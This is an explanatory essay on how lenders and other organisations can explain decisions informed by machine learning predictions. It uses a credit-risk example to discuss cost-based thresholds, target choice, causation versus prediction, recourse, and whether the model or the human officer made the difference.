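# Explaining the causes of organisational decisions informed by machine learning predictions

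## How a prediction becomes part of an organisation's decision

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Organisations use it to estimate things they do not yet know about people. A bank may use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay, an employer whether an applicant will do well in the job, and a judge whether a defendant will offend if released before trial. The estimate informs a decision, and eventually somebody asks a manager to explain that decision. The manager may struggle to answer because both people and software contributed to it, and perhaps nobody in the organisation understands how the software produced its estimate.

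Lending is the standard example, and a common one in practice. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of responding financial firms were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk.

### From past cases to a probability

To build a credit model, a lender's analysts start with records of past loans. Each record contains features, which are facts the model will use as input, such as the borrower's income, the age of the account and how much of the credit card limit the borrower has used. It also contains the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates closely fit those outcomes, and the analysts then test the model on loans they held back from training. The model can then use a new applicant's features to produce a prediction, in this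 case the probability that the applicant will default.

If the model is good, a prediction of 26% means that about 26 in 100 past borrowers with similar records defaulted. The prediction is based on resemblance to past cases, and a feature can help predict default without causing it. The prediction also does not establish what any one person will do. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a young borrower with a high salary and low card use who is very likely to repay but defaults after an accident or job loss. They also point out that the model uses the features in the lender's file, so if the file is wrong, the prediction is based on data that does not match the applicant.

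### The threshold, and what it costs to be wrong

A lender needs a threshold to turn a predicted risk of default into a decision about a loan. The threshold is the predicted value at which the decision changes, and people choose it. Suppose a lender declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. A full explanation of why it refused an applicant with a predicted risk of 26% would include why the threshold was set at 20%.

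The lender can go wrong by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) treats the cost of a missed default as proportional to the customer's credit line. A mistaken refusal costs the lender the profit on that customer, but the lender will usually lend the money to somebody else, so the loss also depends on how profitable and risky the replacement is.

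Write *p* for the predicted probability of default, *D* for the cost of a default and *G* for the cost of losing a good borrower. Lending then costs *pD* on average and declining costs (1 − *p*)*G*, so declining is cheaper when

$$pD > (1-p)G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+D}.$$

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this formula to credit approval, with a separate threshold for each customer because the costs differ so much between customers. The threshold is 20% when *D* is four times *G*, meaning that one default hurts the lender as much as four lost good loans. Suppose 100 applicants each have a predicted default risk of 26%. Lending to all of them would lead to about 26 defaults at 4 units each, a loss of 104 units, while refusing them all would lose 74 good loans, or 74 units, so the lender refuses. At 18%, the expected loss is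 72 units from lending and 82 from refusing, so it lends.

A threshold therefore implies a ratio of costs even if, as is often the case, nobody at the lender worked one out. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) observe that people who apply predictions commonly use a conventional threshold, such as one half, for every case. One half is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and a lender that adopted it would approve the applicant at 26%. Dominitz and Manski cite a much lower threshold from medicine, an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. They also note that when the model's form does not match the world, the threshold that would be best with a correct model may no longer be best.

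*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide whether a deceased donor's kidney stays in the normal sequence of offers or leaves it. As the paper varies the cost ratio from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from about 91% to 10%, so for most predictions a model might produce, the same kidney could stay or leave depending on the ratio. The choice of threshold can also matter more than the choice of model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares an elaborate credit model with a standard one on 6,517 decisions. The elaborate model caught six more defaults and declined four fewer good applicants, and the paper concludes that setting the threshold by explicit costs would achieve more than further work on the model's design.

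*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which uses known information to generate new information, and judgement, which works out the payoff of each action in each possible situation. For example, a bank would approve a card transaction it knew was genuine and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. If it is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through. The paper makes the same point about radiology, where software might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody still has to weigh a biopsy against doing nothing in each case, and the paper leaves open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the process.

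They assume in their model, but do not test, that this kind of judgement needs a human. In later work, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given situation, from "opportunity judgment", seeing where a process could start or improve. A lender uses opportunity judgment when it decides that default is worth predicting.

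In *Book review*, a review of a textbook by Gans, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) objects that judgements about payoffs also involve conflicts between people over whose objectives the software should serve, which he thinks the word "judgement" plays down a little. The loan formula supports his point, because both *D* and *G* are costs to the lender and the formula omits what a wrongly refused applicant loses. Freiesleben and colleagues accordingly say that choosing how much risk of error to accept is an ethical decision that falls to the decision-maker.

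### Who chooses the target and the data

Before anyone can set a threshold, someone has to decide what the model should predict, which is called the target. The target is seldom the thing the organisation cares about. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know about "creditworthiness", which no record contains, so it predicts the probability of a missed payment instead.

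*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the best detailed account of how such a choice comes about. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company. One of its subsidiaries collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car finance and sold those details to dealers as leads. A project manager there wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the business team defined a good lead as one that the dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their approval decisions, so there was little data to train a model on. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb, based on market analysis and "word-of-mouth business wisdom", that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's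 chances of getting finance. From then on, the data scientists worked on predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

So quality had become financeability, then dealers' decisions, then credit scores, then one side of a line at 500. Managers, analysts and data scientists each had a hand in it, and much of the pressure came from what data happened to be lying around. Nobody in the account made a single decision that could be called choosing the target. The line at 500 also sat inside the target itself, where a person looking later for the threshold on the prediction would probably miss it. (The model never went into use. Near the line its accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.)

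A manager who must later explain decisions from such a model may know none of this history. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing targets in hiring, argues that developers tend to take the target as given and focus on accuracy, while hiring managers and senior executives either do not understand the implications of how the target is defined or do not know there are any. The paper does not measure this, but the car-finance case makes it plausible.

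### Where people come in, and what they can see

Organisations connect predictions to decisions in three main ways, which the invented lender can illustrate. Under full automation, software compares the prediction with the 20% threshold and sends the letter. Under recommendation, a loan officer sees the 26%, perhaps with a suggested refusal, and decides. Under filtering, software removes the high-risk applications before the officer opens the queue, and the officer decides among the rest. A lender that filters can truthfully say that its officers decide every case they see, even though software alone decided the applications it removed.

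Recommendation seems to be the most common arrangement in finance, at least for the newest systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's two main financial regulators. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. These figures leave out much older technology, such as credit models that feed a fixed threshold. The regulators' 2024 survey covered every kind of AI and found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, according to Tech Monitor.

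*Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that the value of a prediction depends on the checks and decisions that people add to it, and that training a model to maximise overall accuracy is generally not the best policy.

Whoever makes the decision may still be unable to see how the model computed its prediction from the features. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that much of this literature draws on. The distinction helps because the three sources call for different remedies.

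Of the reasons a model can be hard to understand, complexity gets the most attention. A neural network may combine a vast number of learned parameters, and an engineer with full access to them may still be unable to give the reason for one output. Hafermalz and Huysman (2021) remark in *Please Explain* that not even an engineer can ask a deep learning algorithm why it did something. Secrecy can hide any kind of model, even one that would fit on a single page, when a supplier treats it as a trade secret. This matters in British finance, where DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms class as highly material, and that 34% of firms named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. Lack of training can leave the manager who signs the letters unable to read even an open and fairly simple model that an analyst in the same organisation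 could read.

A course in statistics addresses a manager's lack of training, and a better contract or a court order can address secrecy, but these remedies do little about complexity. The term "opaque model" should refer only to models that are hard to understand because of complexity or secrecy, because a manager who only lacks training can understand the model with help.

### The applicant who asks why

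An applicant now comes to the lender with the 20% threshold. Her card use is high and her account history is short. With everything else about her held the same, the model's predictions for the four possible combinations are these:

| Card use | Account history | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not high | Not short | 10% | Approve |
| High | Not short | 18% | Approve |
| Not high | Short | 14% | Approve |
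| High | Short | 26% | Decline |

High card use alone adds 8 percentage points and a short history alone adds 4. Together they add 16, more than the sum of the two. The lender can get these numbers by running the model on altered inputs, even if nobody there understands how the model calculates them.

The lender declines her, and she asks why. In many places the law requires the lender to answer, but not everyone agrees on what counts as an answer. Hafermalz and Huysman note that an "explanation" might mean the rules fixed in advance, an account of what actually happened, or a reconstruction made afterwards. A manager could tell her any of the following.

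- "Your predicted risk was 26% and our limit is 20%." This is accurate, but it leaves her no wiser about where either number came from.
- "Your card use was too high." The lender would have approved her with the same card use and a longer history. Is card use then the cause, or half of it, and could the manager equally well have named the history?
- "People with high card use and short histories often default." That may be so, but it is about borrowers, and she asked about a decision.
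- "Our loan officer reviewed your file and had concerns." Did the officer have them before seeing the 26%, and would they have led to a refusal without it?
- "A default costs us four times as much as a lost customer, so 20% is a sensible limit." This defends the rule. Whether anyone had it in mind when the lender adopted the rule is a separate matter.
- "Our explanation software lists card use as the main factor." What did the software measure?
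- "The model comes from a supplier and we cannot tell." Is that true, or has nobody at the lender tried to find out?

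## The cause of the decision and the cause of the predicted outcome

Two of the answers the manager could give the applicant sound alike. "Your card use was too high" explains why the lender declined her, while "people with high card use and short histories often default" describes what happens to borrowers once they have a loan. A manager can easily confuse them and tell her that the lender declined her because her card use would have made her default. The lender has no evidence that her card use would have had that effect. It can find out almost exactly why its software refused her, but it may know very little about what makes people default.

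Both are claims about causes, so it helps to fix what a cause is. Suppose, to keep things simple, that software compared the 26% with the 20% threshold and sent the letter. (If a loan officer decided, whether the officer's judgement also made a difference is a further problem.)

### What counts as a cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as handles: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The hard part is "in the right way". Low barometer readings go with storms because low air pressure produces both. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do* for a value that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody observes:

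$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

The philosopher James Woodward spells out what a clean change has to look like. An intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, must meet four conditions:

- It alone fixes the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it.
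- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if being handed a pill makes patients better whatever the pill contains.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path that runs through X.

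X is a cause of Y, in given circumstances, if some intervention on X would change Y. The size of the effect is the difference between Y with and without the intervention, and it can depend on the circumstances. In the loan case, high card use adds 8 percentage points to the prediction if the applicant has a long account history and 12 if she has a short one, so card use has no single effect on the prediction.

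Critics have called this definition circular because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. According to the encyclopedia entry, the definition cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but one can often tell whether a change qualifies as an intervention without already knowing whether X affects Y. The lender's analyst, for example, can know that she altered only one field of the application before she sees whether the prediction changes. The theory also does not require that anyone be able to make the change in practice. A short account history can be a cause of the decline even though the applicant cannot lengthen it at will.

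Lawyers use a quicker test, the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. With lower card use the prediction would have been 14%, and with a longer history 18%. The lender would have approved her at either figure, so her card use and her short history are each but-for causes of the decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts commonly deal with harms that needed several acts together, and they hold each party fully liable. Because both features were needed for the decline, a manager can truthfully call card use *a* cause of it but not *the* cause.

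The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the lender declined everyone above 12%. Lower card use would still leave the applicant at 14%, and a longer history would leave her at 18%, so neither feature passes the test, even though an applicant with neither high card use nor a short history (10%) would get the loan. An analyst who changed one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Courts impose liability anyway when two acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. The interventionist remedy is to combine changes. If the history is first set to "not short", lowering card use changes the decision. At a threshold of 15%, only card use would pass the but-for test. Which of her features caused the decline therefore depends partly on the threshold the lender chose.

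### Declined rather than what?

The model, the electricity supply and her decision to apply were all necessary for the refusal, but listing such causes does not answer her question. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that people narrow the list by asking "why this rather than that?", and that a different "that" calls for a different cause. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it cannot explain why India had a famine and they did not. The explanation may then be that the Indian government had failed to stock enough food. Lipton's rule, roughly, is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the contrasting case.

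The applicant's neighbour also has high card use but has a long history, and the lender approved the neighbour at 18%. The applicant's short history explains the different decisions, and her card use does not, because the neighbour's is also high. Her colleague has a short history but low card use, and the lender approved the colleague at 14%, so here card use explains the difference. The applicant would most naturally ask, "Why did you decline me rather than approve me?", and either feature answers that question.

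Lipton adds that these comparisons with other people usually stand in for one we cannot observe, between a case and itself as it would have been if the effect had not occurred. For the prediction, a lender can come very close to making that comparison by changing one field, running the same application through the same model again and seeing whether the refusal disappears. Such a change meets Woodward's conditions about as well as anything does. The lender cannot change one fact about the applicant's life and rerun it to see whether the predicted outcome would still occur.

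An analyst who re-runs the model with a different value for card use, and every other field held fixed, learns only that field's direct effect on the prediction. If the applicant had actually used her card less last year, other fields might also have changed, such as her savings or her record of late payments. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, calls a what-if analysis invalid when it changes one variable and holds fixed others that depend on it. The re-run therefore supports the statement "with low card use in your file, the model would have predicted 14%", but does not fully support "if you had used your card less, the model would have predicted 14%".

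### An accurate prediction from a feature that does no harm

Now take the other question, what would cause her to default. Suppose that irregular work makes people lean on their credit cards and also makes them miss loan payments, and that card use itself does nothing. Among applicants with short histories, say, 30% of those with unstable work default and 10% of those with stable work, however they use their cards. Say also that 80% of the high card users have unstable work, against 20% of the rest. The default rates are then

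$$\text{high card use: } 0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

$$\text{card use not high: } 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 14\%$$

These are exactly the model's predictions. The model is accurate. Card use has no effect on default, but including it improves the model's predictions because the lender's file has no field for unstable work.

The applicant now pays off her card with a loan from her brother, which the lender cannot see. Her recorded card use falls, the prediction drops to 14% and the lender approves her. Her work is no steadier and her risk is still 26%. If 100 applicants like her did the same, the lender would expect about 14 defaults and get about 26. At 4 units per default, it would lose 104 units instead of the 56 it expected. Refusing all 100 would have limited the loss to 74 units.

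König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change that reverses the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the underlying condition "improvement". In their example, software estimates from symptoms whether a hospital visitor has Covid. Taking cough drops may get an infected visitor let in, but it does not cure the infection. They conclude that someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model relied on, while someone who wants advice needs to know what would change the outcome itself, which depends on facts outside the model. If a lender promises to honour advice that changes only the prediction, it commits itself to misjudging the people who follow that advice.

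A lender's advice to applicants may also stop working. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when applicants follow the advice and the lender then retrains its model. It calculates each action's effect on the applicant's features separately from its effect on their true score. The tests used a partly synthetic loan data set and the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. The more strongly applicants responded, the worse a model that ignored their responses did relative to one that allowed for them. The researchers assumed the causal links and estimated their strengths by regression. The tests therefore show what follows if those links are right, but they are not evidence about what makes real borrowers default.

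Paying down a card might actually reduce risk, since less interest leaves more money for the loan. If card debt caused all the extra risk and unstable work caused none, the lender could see the same 26% and 14%. The lender cannot tell from its data which of these cases is true.

### What it takes to find out why people default

Research on why borrowers default should make a manager cautious. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) studies borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. Such a borrower might default because of this negative equity, because of a life event such as losing a job, or only because both happened. Earlier studies had trouble separating these causes because their data measured life events badly, and a borrower whose job loss goes unrecorded looks like one who walked away by choice. Ganong and Noel addressed this with a comparison group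 of borrowers who had no strategic motive to default. They attribute 6% of the defaults to negative equity alone, 70% to life events alone and 24% to the two in combination. The 6% is about a tenth of what researchers had previously believed.

Low (2022), at the American consumer finance regulator, matched a purpose-built survey to administrative records and found that shocks researchers usually do not observe trigger nearly all mortgage defaults. These shocks include lost income, illness, divorce and increases in the required payment. In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015) used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. They also found that changes in ability to pay, including job loss and disability, had the largest effects on default.

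This evidence makes the unstable-work explanation plausible, although it concerns mortgages rather than personal loans and does not establish what effect card use has. Many of these shocks also happen after the lender has paid out the money, so the application could not have included them. If poor data on misfortunes led specialists to be wrong by a factor of ten, a manager's sense of why customers default deserves little weight.

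### Which claims the lender can support

The things a manager might tell the applicant need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | May the manager assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Your predicted risk was 26%, and our threshold was 20% | The decision record | Yes, if the lender stored both numbers at the time |
| With low card use in your file and nothing else changed, the model would have predicted 14% | A re-run of the same version of the model | Yes, once somebody has done the re-run |
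| Among our past borrowers, those with high card use defaulted more often | Data on past loans | Yes, as a statement about past borrowers |
| High card use makes default more likely | An experiment, or a causal study whose assumptions hold up | Only if the lender has such a study, which few will |
| You would have defaulted because of your card use | None that the lender could get, since it never made the loan | No |

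More evidence for the claim in one row does not support the claim in the next. Data on ten million past loans would strongly support the claim about past borrowers, but would not strengthen the claim that card use makes default more likely. The lender would learn a great deal about the model by re-running it a thousand times, but would gain no new evidence about borrowers.

People slip from the third row to the fourth without noticing because a sensible explanation is usually available. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) uses a public data set to work through example credit scorecards, and lists the direction in which each feature should move the risk. Higher card use goes with higher risk. Higher income goes with lower risk, and the paper adds that this is because it leaves more money available. That reason is probably right, but it comes from general knowledge,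 not from the loan records. The paper also notes that accounts with very low card use can be riskier, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which card debt causes the harm.

Managers should use the explanation in the second row more often. It is a true causal claim about the decision, it is easy to check, and it does not commit the lender to any claim about the applicant's character or prospects.

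### The causes that belong to the lender

So far, the re-run has changed only facts about the applicant. Woodward's test also applies to the lender's own choices, and several of them pass. The lender would have approved her with any threshold of 26% or more. Under the cost formula, it would have set a threshold of about 26% if it had judged a default to be as bad as 2.8 lost customers instead of four. Checking this takes only the record and some arithmetic.

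Showing that the training data made a difference is harder. If the lender trained its model on loans from a recession, the same application might have scored below 20% with a model trained on ordinary years. To find out, the analysts would have to retrain the model on other years and score her application again, which they can do only if they kept the data and the training procedure. The effect of the choice of target can be even harder to test. A lender that predicts any missed payment could have predicted only loans it had to write off, but it can train that model only if it recorded write-offs. It would also need a new threshold, because a write-off costs more than a late payment.

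Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give cases where the choice of target did damage. Health costs were a poor measure of health needs, and a school's past results were a poor guide to one pupil's grade. They discuss this under the justification of the model as a whole, which they separate from information that helps one person contest one decision. The separation is useful, but an explanation of what caused a decision should still include these choices, because the threshold made a difference to the decision about this applicant, just as her card use did.

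Naming only a rejected applicant's features is a fair answer if she wants to know how she differed from people whom the lender approved under the same rule. It can mislead her if the rule has changed. Suppose the lender cut its threshold from 30% to 20% in June, and a friend with the same record got a loan in May. Her card use cannot explain why the lender approved her friend and rejected her, because her friend's was just as high. "Your card use was too high" would be true, but it would leave her believing that something about her explained the different outcomes.

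Choosing which of her features to cite is also a problem. Huang and Grote stress that many statements of the form "with a different X, you would have succeeded" are true of the same decision, so whoever writes the letter can pick the convenient one. They use the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers' software rejected after personality tests. Perhaps either a better test score or more work experience would have got him an interview. An employer could then truthfully mention only the experience, and Behm would never learn that he had grounds for complaint. Checking features one at a time can also miss a cause. Huang and Grote describe a model in which neither being white nor being a man would have helped an applicant on its own, but being a white man would have. This has the same structure as the loan at a 12% threshold, and the number of combinations to check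 grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.

Advice to the applicant similarly implies that it is up to her to change, as Huang and Grote also note. That implication is at least debatable if she could have had the loan with a different threshold or a better target.

### When a prediction is enough

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard reason for thinking that a lender may use the model without knowing what causes default. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. But an official who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, since umbrellas have no effect on the weather.

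They put this in a formula. Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing a little more of $X_0$ is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

The prediction term is how much the action itself is worth, given the outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so one has to predict $Y$ to evaluate it. The causation term is how much the action changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. This term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. For a rain dance, the prediction term is zero, because dancing has no value apart from the rain it might bring. Most real decisions involve both terms.

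"Prediction Policy Problems" uses the example of hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies of something else within the year benefits little. The paper uses American Medicare claims to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. It estimates that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile procedures. Using the prediction doesn't require knowing why those patients die.

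Kleinberg and colleagues count judging borrowers' creditworthiness among the prediction problems, which seems right for a plain yes-or-no decision on a fixed loan. The lender wants to avoid losses, and an accurate 26% estimate of default risk serves that purpose whether card use causes default or only accompanies it. But relying on prediction alone creates a problem when the lender has to explain the decision. The paper also warns that methods tuned to predict $Y$ give few useful guarantees about the weights inside the model. In its example, one feature has an estimated weight of 4, give or take 10. A good forecaster would shrink that weight, perhaps to zero, because its noise would harm the predictions more than its information would improve them. The model then predicts better, but the weight no longer estimates the feature's effect on anything except the model's own output.

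Some lending decisions can also affect whether the borrower defaults, so they are not umbrella problems. If the lender approves the applicant at a higher interest rate, the larger instalments may themselves push her towards default, and Low lists increases in required payments among the triggers. Choosing a credit limit or offering a payment holiday can affect the outcome too. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* objects more generally that the split between prediction and causation leaves out the step from a prediction to an intervention. A school may accurately predict which pupils will struggle without knowing what would help them.

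Using a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that models which forecast patients' outcomes can do harm when doctors act on them, even if the forecasts are accurate, and points out that deploying such a model is itself an intervention. Similarly, a lender that charges more to borrowers a model rates as risky could cause more of them to default, then take the defaults as proof that the model was right.

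### What causal machine learning adds, and what it assumes

When a decision affects the outcome being predicted, some organisations now use causal machine learning, which estimates how the outcome would differ under different actions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Machine Learning Approach Answers What-If Questions* says that ordinary machine learning is enough for judging whether a customer will repay a loan, and recommends the causal kind for questions such as whether a 10% discount will bring a customer back. The method needs data on past decisions, their outcomes, and confounders, which are factors that affected both. At the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, the decision was whether to promote an article on a front page, the outcome was a score combining traffic, engagement and subscriptions, and the confounders included the hour of the day and the article's format. The editors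 learned that promoting the editor in chief's pieces, which they had done sparingly, raised clicks and subscriptions considerably.

A lender could study repayment in the same way, with the interest rate or the credit limit as the decision. The analysts would first draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and then fit a model for each variable using only its direct causes. To evaluate a change, they would set one variable and calculate the effects on the variables that depend on it, directly or indirectly. This avoids the mistake in the ordinary re-run, which leaves the other fields frozen. Zapata Gonzalez does this with models simple enough for people to read, and reports competitive predictions and usable what-if analysis. Readability alone would not have been enough, since a readable model can still describe only correlations.

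All of this depends on the graph, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that in practice nobody can confirm that a graph is exactly right. The usual concern is an unrecorded common cause. In the unstable-work example, an analyst who had each borrower's work history could compare people with similar jobs and would find that card use makes no difference, since 30% of those with unstable work and 10% of the others default however they use their cards. An analyst without the work histories would draw an arrow from card use to default, run the same software, and report a nonexistent effect of 12 percentage points. An experiment avoids this problem where one is possible. The electrical company Hitachi ABB checked its causal model's recommendation by switching one machine in its semiconductor production and keeping the others the same. A lender can randomise an interest rate within limits, but it cannot realistically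 assign people unstable work.

MIT Sloan Management Review also cautions that the method predicts what an action will do without explaining why, and suggests that "counterfactual prediction" would be a better name. The method is further limited in answering the applicant's question, because even a perfect causal model of default describes borrowers, not the lender's decision. If the lender declined her using the ordinary model and a 20% threshold, the manager has to examine that model and threshold to tell her why.

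## Whether the prediction or the person made the difference

At many lenders, a loan officer sees the 26% prediction, perhaps reads the file, and declines the application. The manager can then tell the applicant that "our officer made the decision", while the applicant suspects that the computer made it, and both may be right.

"The officer decided" can mean that he had the power to approve the loan and chose not to, which is true whenever the lender would have honoured an approval. It can also mean that his view of the application made the difference, so that an officer with another view would have looked at the same 26% and approved. "The model decided" means that the prediction made the difference, so that the applicant would have got the loan if it had been lower. Both the prediction and the officer can make a difference to the same decision. They did here if this officer would have approved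 her at 14% and a more lenient officer would have approved her even at 26%, just as her card use and her short history both made a difference to the prediction.

The but-for test works well in that case, but less well when the lender would have refused her anyway, which is common in an office.

### When the refusal would have come anyway

An officer might read the file first, decide to decline because of the short account history, and only then see the prediction of 26%. A colleague might see the 26% first and decline without opening the file. Had the prediction been 14%, she would have read the file and declined because of the short history.

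Both officers would refuse the applicant whatever the prediction. By the but-for test, then, the prediction made no difference in either case. That seems right for the first officer but wrong for the second, who acted only on the prediction.

Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In their standard example, two children throw stones at a bottle. One stone smashes it, and the other flies through the space where the bottle had been. The first stone causes the bottle to break, even though the second would have broken it otherwise.

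Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by changing the suspected cause while holding some of the other facts as they actually were. The second officer never read the file. If the file stays unread and the prediction drops to 14%, she has no reason to decline, so the prediction caused her refusal. The first officer had already read the file and decided, and with that held fixed, a lower prediction would not change the decision. Both officers would have declined anyway, so to tell the two cases apart, a manager needs to know what each officer looked at and in what order.

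In overdetermination, neither cause preempts the other. The loan with a 12% threshold was one example. Suppose also that a lender requires both a prediction of 20% or less and a favourable report from an officer who has not seen the prediction, and a clerk refuses any application that fails either check. If an applicant fails both, the manager should tell her so and explain that either failure would have been enough for a refusal. A careless manager could truthfully say of each failure that it made no difference, because the other would still have led to a refusal.

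Suppose an officer always follows the prediction, and has declined all 200 applications with a prediction above 20% and approved every one below it. He decided each case in the sense that he could have done otherwise. But the predictions explain why he declined the applicant and approved her neighbour at 18%, because his reading of the files didn't change any outcome. His habit of following the prediction did make a difference if a colleague who weighed the files would have approved her.

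A loan officer's record of agreeing with the prediction does not prove that he follows it. An officer who ignored the prediction but weighed the same facts in the same way could have an identical record. A high rate of agreement between people and software is therefore weak evidence that the software influences the people. To find out whether it does, the lender has to see what its officers decide without the prediction.

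Sometimes the prediction breaks a tie. An officer who has read the file and still cannot decide sees 26% and declines the application, though he would have approved it at 18%. The prediction passes the but-for test even if he gave it little weight. A manager can then truthfully tell the applicant that "the score was only one of many factors", but she will probably conclude that the score did not matter much, when it settled the outcome in her case.

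If a filter removed a loan application before any officer opened the queue, no officer's judgement caused the refusal. This is true even if the officers would have declined the applicant too, because the filter pre-empted them. At most, the lender can point to a manager's decision to install the filter.

### The share of refusals that needed the score

Nobody can watch the same officer decide the same application twice, once with the prediction and once without, but a lender can compare groups of applicants. Suppose it takes many applicants like this one, all with predictions above 20%, and shows officers the prediction for a randomly chosen half. Officers decline 60% of the applicants whose predictions they see and 40% of the others.

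Pearl defined a quantity for this situation, the probability of necessity (PN). Here it is the probability that an applicant whom an officer declined after seeing the score would have got the loan if the officer had seen none:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{approved if no score shown} \mid \text{score shown and declined}).$$

It may seem that the answer must be 20 out of 60, or one third. That is only the minimum. Each applicant belongs to one of four groups: those whom officers would decline either way, those whom they would approve either way, those whom they would decline only with the score, and those whom they would decline only without it. The experiment fixes two totals, 60 declines with the score and 40 without, and several divisions of 100 applicants fit both:

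| Declined only without the score | Declined only with the score | Declined either way | Approved either way | Share of the 60 refusals that needed the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | One third |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | One half |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | All |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general limits. For a randomised experiment like this one they are

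$$\frac{0.60 - 0.40}{0.60} = \frac{1}{3} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{1 - 0.40}{0.60}\right) = 1.$$

PN is exactly one third if showing the score never turns a decline into an approval. That condition could easily be false, though lenders will be tempted to assume it. An officer who suspected a higher risk might find a score of 26% reassuring. Another might phone the applicant because the score is high, and hear a good explanation for the card use.

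The effect of a filter is easier to measure. The lender could send officers a random sample of the applications the filter refused, without telling them where the applications came from. If the officers declined 70% of them, the filter was necessary for 30% of its refusals. This figure is exact because a filter that refuses everything above 20% cannot turn an officer's refusal into an approval.

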